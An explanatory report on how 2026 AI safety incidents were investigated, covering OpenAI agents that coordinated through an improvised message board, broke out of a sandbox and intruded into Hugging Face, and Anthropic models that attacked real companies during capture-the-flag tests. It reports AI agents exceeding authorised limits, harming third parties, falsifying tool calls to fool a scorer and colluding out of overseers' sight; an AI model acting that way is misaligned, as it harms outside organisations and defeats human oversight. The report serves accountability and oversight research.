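# Independent Investigation of AI Safety Incidents

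## What is being investigated: definitions and the 2026 cases

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts outside what its developer or user authorised. In an independent investigation, people who do not work for the company that built the system try to establish what happened, why, and whether it could happen again. The need for such investigations became clear in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each disclosed that models being tested had broken into the computers of outside organisations. Nobody at either company had told the models to attack those organisations. Both companies investigated themselves and opened part of the work to outsiders.

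### Agents, sandboxes and transcripts

The systems in these cases were agents. An agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop. The model writes a command, the software executes it and returns the output, and the model writes its next command based on that output. A command and its output are called a tool call. Before acting, the model usually writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, which may not reflect what causes the action. The transcript records one run, from the opening instructions to the last output.

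Developers run risky tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep an AI agent away from other systems. A sandbox breach occurs when the agent reaches those systems anyway, whether it breaks a barrier or passes through one that somebody left open.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 describes a small example. On 12 May, an agent in a training run received a task that depended on a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent, in a different environment, might have a copy. OpenAI had given the agents a shared store of software packages so that they could install the tools they needed. The agent left a file there containing the note "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" An investigator reading that run would find an instruction, reasoning, an action and its result. The next day, other agents began to find such notes,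 and in time they wrote their own.

OpenAI had set up the store for packages and had not authorised agents to correspond through it, so the note counts as an incident. Because it harmed nobody, it was also a near miss. Near misses are easy to ignore because they seem minor. A stray text file on a server would not ordinarily prompt an inquiry, yet by July a reworked version of this channel was carrying tens of thousands of messages.

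### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The July incident began during tests with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must find and exploit flaws in software. Developers use such tests to measure what a model could do in an attacker's hands, so OpenAI ran the agents with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI used its own infrastructure. The benchmark's maintainers had no part in operating the test, according to a timeline from Hugging Face, whose systems the agents later entered. The security writer Schneier (2026) quotes the timeline in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

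Earlier agents had taken over and overloaded the package store, which in hindsight was one of several missed warnings. Engineers rebuilt it, and runs resumed on 7 July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest outside account of what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They write that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, including the commercial GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. An unintended fault in the benchmark made some tasks impossible, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of one another in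 the package store and set up a message board in it. Roughly 1,200 agents took part, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them went on to join an attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and the agents had inferred that it might hold material related to their test. The sandbox should have blocked internet access, but the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package store to reach Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

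Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July but puts the time inside its infrastructure at roughly two and a half days. The weblog post *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes both figures. They are consistent because the longer period includes preparation before entry. OpenAI dates the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server to early on 11 July.

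Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but could not name the model behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems. This activity had not contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and they contacted Hugging Face about them on 20 July. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. The programmer Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), based on a conference talk by OpenAI, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that its own agents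 were responsible.

On 21 July, a day after tracing the attack to its own agents, OpenAI (2026) announced the attribution and wrote that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. On 26 August it published the technical report and a shorter statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the METR and Redwood report came out the same day. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how the automated scorer worked, and that stealing answers was secondary. On this later reading, OpenAI had correctly identified the agents as its own but was wrong about their main aim.

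### Response, evaluation, audit and enforcement

The intrusion required incident response as well as investigation. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders terminated six pods (units of running software) that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that carried the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts. Hugging Face had already closed the routes into its servers, rebuilt the compromised machines and begun replacing its credentials. These steps were incident response, which deals with what must be stopped immediately. A responder can cancel a stolen credential without knowing why an agent took it, but an investigator has to ask how the agent got it, what the agent was doing at the time and which conditions allowed the theft.

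Pre-release evaluation estimates how often a model will behave in a certain way. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by getting out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. An evaluator thinking about the July intrusion would want a similar estimate of how often a given model goes outside a weak barrier when its task is impossible. Hugging Face could not have learned from such a rate who was in its servers on 11 July or how they got there, and an evaluator could not calculate the rate from an account of that one intrusion, however thorough.

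Auditors need a standard to check against. METR also does audits, so not every METR document is an incident investigation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold.

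An auditor of the July event would check whether OpenAI's test conditions and its staff's decisions complied with the company's own safety rules. Such an audit could find no violations and still leave the incident unexplained, because the rules may not cover the behaviour that occurred. OpenAI concedes that agents' behaviour may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's investigation process or its planned remedies, which were outside their scope.

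Enforcement assigns liability. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its own tests. A prosecutor or court would want to know who is legally liable for a break-in that no human ordered, and would need proof to a legal standard. An investigator can explain the same event without settling who is liable. Anthropic, writing about its own incidents, cites the engineering practice of the blameless postmortem, a review that looks for what went wrong without blaming individuals.

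### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. Staff had identified three incidents by the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, is based on a review of 141,006 test runs. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its search had missed. These runs included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It described these findings in a longer assessment in September 2026, which labels the incidents A to D.

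All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a piece of secret data, the flag. The same contractor, Irregular, had built the exercises. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic traced the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. The instructions also did not limit where the model could look for the flag. Seven runs, involving four models, ended in intrusions, and each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

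In incident A, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry programmers use to install most Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

Incident B accounts for four of the seven runs. Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and broke into that company's systems instead. In July Anthropic wrote that in these runs the model had taken credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In September it wrote that the model had also deleted records, which its July account did not mention.

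In incident C, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. In incident D, which happened in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic has studied D in less depth than the others, partly because it found the case later and the model is older.

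### Whether the models escaped

Press reports described these cases as breakouts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out of what was supposed to be an isolated testing environment". Anthropic, however, wrote that Claude had used an open path, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited a vulnerability to get out. It also wrote that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape in any of the three cases it then knew of.

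It is unclear whether a model "escaped" if its instructions denied it internet access but the connection was there all along. The word implies something about both the barrier and the agent's purpose, and the two need different evidence. Network records can show whether an agent reached systems that the sandbox should have kept from it. This happened in all four of Anthropic's incidents, so each was a sandbox breach. Whether the agent was trying to get free depends on what it took its surroundings to be, and Anthropic changed its mind about that. In July it wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, but in September it said that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model wrote about itself. An investigator who writes "escaped" in the first summary has answered the harder question of purpose before examining it, whereas the records can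 immediately support "reached outside systems through an open connection."

Anthropic had a reason to stress that the path was open, since this helped it class its incidents as closer to an operating failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. The two companies' incidents do differ, but less clearly than Anthropic's list of differences suggests. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier to reach the internet, but in the same incident they reached one another without breaking through any. They built the first message board in May with credentials that OpenAI had given them, and the July board required only the permissions an agent needs to install packages.

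Another case involved no breach. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates this case from the misconfigured ones because the internet access was intentional. It is still an incident because the model acted outside what the institute had authorised.

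Incidents A to D meet the definition because harm alone is sufficient, and in these incidents 15 systems ran hostile code and a company lost records. Whether the models exceeded their authorisation is less clear. They were instructed to attack something but had no list of permitted targets, so one could argue that nothing in their instructions forbade what they did. A definition that required both a broken barrier and an explicit prohibition would exclude all four incidents.

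### Who investigated

OpenAI led the inquiry into its own agents. The security firm CrowdStrike, one of the experts OpenAI had retained to assist its outside lawyers, helped validate the main findings. Hugging Face analysed its own logs and brought in forensic specialists, whom it did not name. Its later post-mortem ran to 23 pages (Fortune, 2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises.

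Irregular opened its own investigation into Anthropic's incidents, although the exercises it had built also needed investigating. METR signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's November 2026 report on the pace of Anthropic's research is separate from this investigation.

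| Case | Developer | Affected organisation | Security or testing firm | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI: technical report, 26 August | Hugging Face: disclosure of 16 July, later post-mortem | CrowdStrike, for OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research: Wijk and colleagues, 26 August |
| Anthropic's incidents A to D | Anthropic: 30 July; fuller assessment in September | The two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the activity | Irregular, which built the exercises | METR, by agreement with Anthropic |
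| AISI test of Mythos 5 | Anthropic: 23 October | | | AISI, which also ran the test: first report, 4 August |

These inquiries drew on one another. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem and used the METR and Redwood findings in its technical report. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims. Where two of the documents agree, they may therefore be relying on the same evidence. The link between OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion does rest on separate evidence, because each company had found the same stolen credentials in its own files before either knew they were investigating the same event.

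## Deciding which questions and dates to cover

The scope of an investigation is the set of questions, dates, models and systems that the investigators may examine. A limit on any of these can cause them to miss a finding. OpenAI and METR agreed on the scope of their investigation on 29 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents, while OpenAI's staff were still working out what had happened.

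An investigation can leave a decision unexamined if none of its questions cover it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June to agents probing its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package store as a message board, and on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. METR was free to examine that date, but none of its questions asked how OpenAI's staff responded. The chronology published by Wijk and colleagues has no entry between 26 June and an outage on 4 July.

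An investigation that starts too late can miss the cause of an event. According to OpenAI, replacing the package store on 6 July erased all its messages, yet by 8 July agents had built a new message board there. Those agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained during the period when earlier agents had a message board and unintended internet access. An investigator who looks only at July could conclude that the agents came up with the idea themselves, and would need to go back to May to ask whether the model had learned to look for a way to communicate.

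An investigation limited to certain models can miss where a behaviour might spread. OpenAI told METR that it had never intended the research model for production. METR's scope did not include whether the model might still have influenced OpenAI's products, for example by generating training data for other models.

Limiting which systems an investigation covers can hide victims. Wijk and colleagues looked for systems that the agents had broken into on their way to Hugging Face, but they had no mandate to investigate whether agents had used the same message board to attack unrelated targets. Investigators under such a limit may find a single main victim only because they were not allowed to look elsewhere.

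### The seven questions

On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR published a general proposal for investigating AI incidents. The first six questions closely resemble ones in that proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary.

| Question | Answer in brief |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and had OpenAI deployed them or meant them for release? | The internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents and the commercial GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5% |
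| What prompts and instructions did the agents receive? | An ExploitGym task with an order to use one specified software flaw, and later requests from other agents |
| What was the sequence of key actions? | Main message board on 8 July, working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, break-in on 11 July, most agents stopped on 12 July |
| What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change? | Of 100 agents that joined at the peak hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer; many recognised that the attack was outside their task |
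| Did agents take active steps to conceal their actions? | Yes: at least 96 transcripts contain tool calls that agents had falsified, mostly in small tests of ways to fool the scorer |
| Did different agents collaborate significantly? | Yes: hundreds divided up work on shared projects |
| Did the nature of the benchmark contribute? | Yes: impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat |

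OpenAI's added question was reasonable, because the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The answer also revealed choices OpenAI had made in running the test, such as launching tens of thousands of agents at once and giving some of them budgets large enough to run for days.

But the question is about the test, and the agreement has no matching question about training. That omission may matter, because a similar incident happened during training on 8 May, outside the date window. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files that it could not reach, and it tried but failed to break into the package store to get to the internet. Its task was impossible but was not part of a hacking benchmark. Almost every agent studied in July had been set a hacking task, so investigators cannot use the July transcripts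 alone to separate the effect of the benchmark from the effect of impossible tasks in general.

### What the agreement left out

METR's general proposal contained three questions that its agreement with OpenAI did not include: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training and could be corrected. The two organisations also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

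The investigation still produced some evidence on the excluded questions. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to build improvised message boards since at least May. Wijk and colleagues report this in a footnote. It suggests a pattern, but they had no mandate to establish how common the behaviour was.

The transcripts also contain signs of restraint. One agent decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's servers because of the ethical risk. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). These cases show what the agents did in July, but they don't show whether the agents would do worse in other situations. Finding out would require running the model again under different conditions, and METR could not do that with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated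 and encrypted it. Adding this question to the investigation's list would therefore not have been enough to answer it.

Because the investigation excluded safeguards, OpenAI's claim that the guardrails in its commercial products would have detected the incident as unsafe rests on its own analysis and has yet to be properly checked by outsiders. Wijk and colleagues thought the filters OpenAI had switched off for the test would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, but assessing this was outside their scope.

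OpenAI published unflattering facts about its own response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) used the technical report to describe signals that the company had missed or failed to act on. But the public lacks an outsider's judgement of why staff let the run continue on 27 June, and whether they would decide differently now. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

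### The date window

OpenAI chose the period that the investigation covered, which matters for judging METR's independence. It told METR that the period began on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the package store that day, and ended on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. The end date is well supported, since Hugging Face also reports cutting the agents off on 13 July and the transcripts are consistent with that date. Wijk and colleagues could not check whether the access on 26 June was the first.

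The window's start and end dates follow different criteria. It opens with a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and closes with the end of the attack on Hugging Face. If both dates had depended on the security of OpenAI's systems, the window would have stayed open until at least 19 July. Basing both on the Hugging Face attack could have moved the start to 8 July, when agents began trying to fetch material from the site.

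Much of the earlier activity was serious. OpenAI writes that by 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the package store, partly with the help of information on the first message board. An internal team noticed both the board and the forbidden internet access at about that time. On the same date, agents in an unrelated workload found six Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion, when its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers more than six weeks later. METR could not pursue the May incident because both the start date and the exclusion of wider patterns ruled it out.

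The window also ended before the worst damage to OpenAI itself. On 19 July, agents took control of a machine that the package store ran on and moved into connected systems. In a separate run that day, agents using a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. They used these to regain administrator access, took over a cloud computing cluster and created public entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet.

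Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, told the New York Times, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important than the part METR had examined, both for judging how severe the incident was and for knowing whether OpenAI was fixing it. Redwood had supplied one of the three investigators, so he was criticising the limits of his own organisation's inquiry. The events of 19 July support his view, because a second model had picked up what the first had left behind, so shutting down the first would not have ended the problem.

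The end date limited what the investigation could conclude even about a question within its scope. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier parts of its own transcript by 13 July, but they could not rule out that agents succeeded later, after gaining more control over OpenAI's systems.

The investigation formally covered 18 days, but press accounts described a shorter period. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that OpenAI had asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, and The Indian Express described a single week. Virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. For the first 11 days, the investigators saw one transcript, which they had requested, and otherwise relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. The press accounts were therefore wrong about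 the agreed dates but fairly accurate about the period the evidence covered. Readers of any such investigation need to know how much evidence came from each part of the period, as well as its start and end dates.

### Anthropic's widening search

METR began with a known event, whereas Anthropic began its search without knowing whether there was anything to find. Anthropic limited the first pass to about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It relied on an AI agent to search them because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, but the agent missed the runs that included the January incident. The approach was also weak because it depended on staff knowing which test environments were connected to the internet, and the incidents had happened because people were mistaken about that.

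Staff noticed the gap only because they had to prepare evidence for an outsider, METR. They then searched about 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in the first search. The transcripts included everything from the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to hacking and records from training. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2% of the total, which Claude reviewed in a second scan. The search found the same four incidents.

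Anthropic already knew of all four cases before the large scan, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents the scan as how it found them. The scan was useful as a check. It recovered every known case, which is some reason to trust it when it found nothing else, but four cases are a small test. It also looked for only one kind of problem. An agent that left notes for other agents on an internal server, as OpenAI's did in May, might show no sign of internet access and never reach the second scan.

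Anthropic's agreement with METR allows the scope to widen further, because it gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, in October the company also gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Investigators with such access should find it easier to follow a lead from one month into another without negotiating new dates.

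### A quick inquiry and a longer one

In the July proposal, METR argued that developers should log every incident and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two areas that a full investigation would cover.

Investigators would examine the behaviour itself: which models were involved, under what conditions and with what safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further. They would also ask whether the behaviour came from particular runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or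 months and suggested that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

The agreement with OpenAI covered most of the first area and almost none of the second. That was a defensible place to start, because an early inquiry can help people outside the company. If OpenAI had waited to disclose the attack until it understood the causes, Anthropic would probably have begun its own search later, and the January incident would have stayed hidden for longer.

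Working quickly made some findings less reliable than others. OpenAI's early identification of its own agents proved correct, but both companies later had to revise their explanations of why their models acted as they did. METR's inquiry would also have reached wrong conclusions if it had ended after the two days originally planned. By then it had about 285 transcripts, and later analysis showed that these contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators learned only on their third visit, in mid-August, that agents had successfully falsified tool calls. Ajeya Cotra told the New York Times that their view of the incident had changed "in big ways" over the six days.

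A longer inquiry also has drawbacks. Other developers keep running similar tests while they wait for the findings, and the inquiry may not find a clear cause. For example, Anthropic searched its training data for the source of Mythos 5's tendency to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet, and could not identify a single root cause.

Investigators should run a short inquiry first and limit what it claims. Within days, they can usually say which models and organisations were involved and whether the activity has stopped. They should leave motive and any cause in training to a second stage, which the developer should agree to at the outset.

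### When to investigate fully, and when to widen the scope

No developer can give every incident months of attention. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 cases across four companies, as The Decoder notes, and that was before the summer. Laws on reporting set their own thresholds, but a developer also needs a way to decide which incidents justify a search for causes. Any one of the following should be enough:

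- An agent entered or altered an outside organisation's system without permission.
- An agent gained enough control over the developer's systems to disable monitoring or change the evidence.
- The behaviour returned after a fix, or appeared in an unrelated kind of task.
- The incident stopped short of serious harm only by luck.

The last test requires running an experiment as well as reading the record. In Anthropic's incident C, the model stopped its attack. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the recorded transcript, it continued the attack in most cases, so the recorded outcome had made it look safer than it was.

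Under these tests, OpenAI would only have logged the first note of 12 May. The use of strangers' credentials on 26 May and the administrator access of 26 June would each have triggered a full investigation. This is easy to say in hindsight, and such tests work only if somebody notices the behaviour. They may also be too broad. The 44 cases include sandbox breaches and agents gaining privileges they should not have had, so many might qualify, and a developer would still have to decide which to investigate first.

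Once an investigation is under way, certain findings should reopen its scope:

| Finding | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| The behaviour was already under way at the start of the window, or continued after the end | A transcript from 26 June shows an agent discovering a message board that others had already set up |
| A similar case turns up outside the material searched | Anthropic's January incident |
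| Another model continues the behaviour | The second model that entered OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July |
| The evidence supplied covers only a minority of the activity | METR's first 285 transcripts |
| An answer depends on an excluded question | An OpenAI researcher suggested that agents followed one another's requests because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate |

Anthropic widened its search when it found the January case. OpenAI gave METR more transcripts when the first set proved too small, but the dates and questions did not change. The transcript from 26 June was a strong reason to move the start date, since it showed that the message boards existed before the period under investigation.

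Investigators also have to decide when to stop widening the investigation. One workable rule is to stop when a much larger search finds every known case and no new ones as serious, as Anthropic's did. This rule works only if the search can detect the kinds of behaviour that the investigators are worried about.

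## What makes an investigator independent

OpenAI chose who would investigate the Hugging Face attack and which dates they could examine, and it had the right to remove material from their report. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless used the word "independent" in the title. It is hard to decide whether the word fits if independence is a single quality that an investigator either has or lacks, because an investigator may refuse a company's money but let the company edit the report, or do the reverse.

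Independence is easier to judge by asking narrower questions: who appoints the investigators, who pays them, who sets the scope, who controls access to the evidence, who may edit or redact the report, and who depends on whom for future work.

| Part | What full independence would require | The Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Somebody other than the developer picks the investigators | OpenAI invited METR; Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked under contract to METR |
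| Payment | The developer gives the investigators nothing of value | No fee, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models |
| Scope | The investigators set the questions and dates and can extend them | OpenAI set the dates; the two sides agreed on seven questions |
| Access | The investigators can demand evidence | OpenAI decided what to share, and shared more when asked |
| Editing and redaction | The investigators alone decide what to publish | OpenAI could redact non-public information; METR could describe its terms and state whether important redactions remained |
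| Future work | The investigators lose nothing if the developer dislikes the report | METR needs developers to keep inviting it |

The inquiry scores best on payment and worst on appointment and scope. Redaction and future work are harder to score because they depend on how OpenAI used its rights and how the investigators responded to the pressure they were under.

### Money and free access

METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments. For this one it accepted API credits, which cover the cost of running a company's models from outside software, and it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. That is a small sum for METR, which announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

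METR's donors include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute. METR refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. This rule seems to have been looser in the past. In an undated forum post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that the organisation was open to gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

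Barnes also listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives. Several companies provided it for general research, even when METR was not evaluating anything for them. This support is harder to replace than cash because only OpenAI can supply its unreleased models, while another donor could have covered the $400,000.

METR had a second project inside OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had a researcher there testing the company's system for monitoring its own agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Two of the three visits for the Hugging Face inquiry took place during those weeks, so a disagreement over one project could have put the other at risk.

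Wijk and colleagues acknowledge this pressure in a footnote. They write that METR's work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that they knew their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after the next serious incident. They say these considerations affected judgement calls they made while drafting, editing and redacting, but they stand by their claims and conclusions on the seven questions.

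Few investigators would volunteer such an admission, but readers cannot tell which judgement calls it refers to. The assurance that follows covers only the claims the investigators chose to make, not what they left out or played down.

### What OpenAI could change

Before the work began, OpenAI agreed that METR and Redwood could give a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms, but it kept the right to redact any other non-public information. The two sides then looked for wording that would tell readers where OpenAI had removed something. A statement at the top of the report says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text says so.

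The redactions the report does note are mostly minor. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name. The biggest loss is the original wording of the paraphrased passages, because what an agent meant is often the point in dispute, and a reader who sees only a paraphrase has to accept the investigators' interpretation.

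OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of this is ordinary fact-checking, since OpenAI's staff knew their own systems better than visitors could. Changes to emphasis are different, because a report can state every fact correctly and still put an awkward one where few people will read it. For example, the evidence that these models had built message boards before July is in a footnote. Nothing suggests that OpenAI asked for this, and the topic was out of scope, but under the terms, readers can't rule it out. The investigators could have settled such doubts by publishing a list of the changes OpenAI requested, with confidential details removed.

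METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had already made almost the same redaction statement about the four companies that took part, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In an earlier review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) described the evidence it had seen and found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. In each case, an outsider who had seen more than the public could vouch that the public was not missing anything vital, which works well as long as the company redacts lightly.

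### Terms since August

On 9 September 2026, Anthropic announced an eight-week agreement that lets its employees share confidential information with METR, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Both METR and Anthropic must consent to any extension, so METR could not follow up a new lead from the eighth week unless Anthropic agreed.

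The eight weeks, counted from the announcement, ended on 4 November. METR's list of updates contained no report on Anthropic's incidents on 23 November. METR had probably not published its findings by then, though the missing entry is weak evidence because the list also leaves out the Hugging Face report.

The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system had stricter publication terms than the Hugging Face inquiry, though both involved the same three organisations at about the same time. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

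OpenAI has good security reasons for keeping the details of its monitoring private. Those reasons do not justify letting it also control whether readers learn of a redaction, since knowing that something was removed reveals very little.

The pilot, which began in July, had not met the standard of editorial independence that both companies had endorsed by the time the summary came out on 22 October. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe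 all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The companies say they worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. This concern is reasonable even when evaluators mean no harm, because attackers could steal information from them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its public-facing infrastructure, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

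However, two remedies under discussion would make evaluators less independent. One is to have company employees observe the evaluators at work, which could make other staff less willing to speak freely. The other is to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, as METR did in mid-August when it was inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. An evaluator confined to one company has much more to lose by offending it than one that works with several.

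Anthropic published better terms for METR later in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them provided it doesn't reveal the redacted material. This right matters because it lets METR tell readers both that something was redacted and that it considers the redaction unjustified.

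Other evaluators get less freedom to publish. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. SecureBio therefore has to satisfy Anthropic to gain more freedom to criticise it.

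METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, though not an incident investigation, shows how a right to redact can keep evidence from the public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's account in thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and disclose that its findings depended on redacted material. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warning that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

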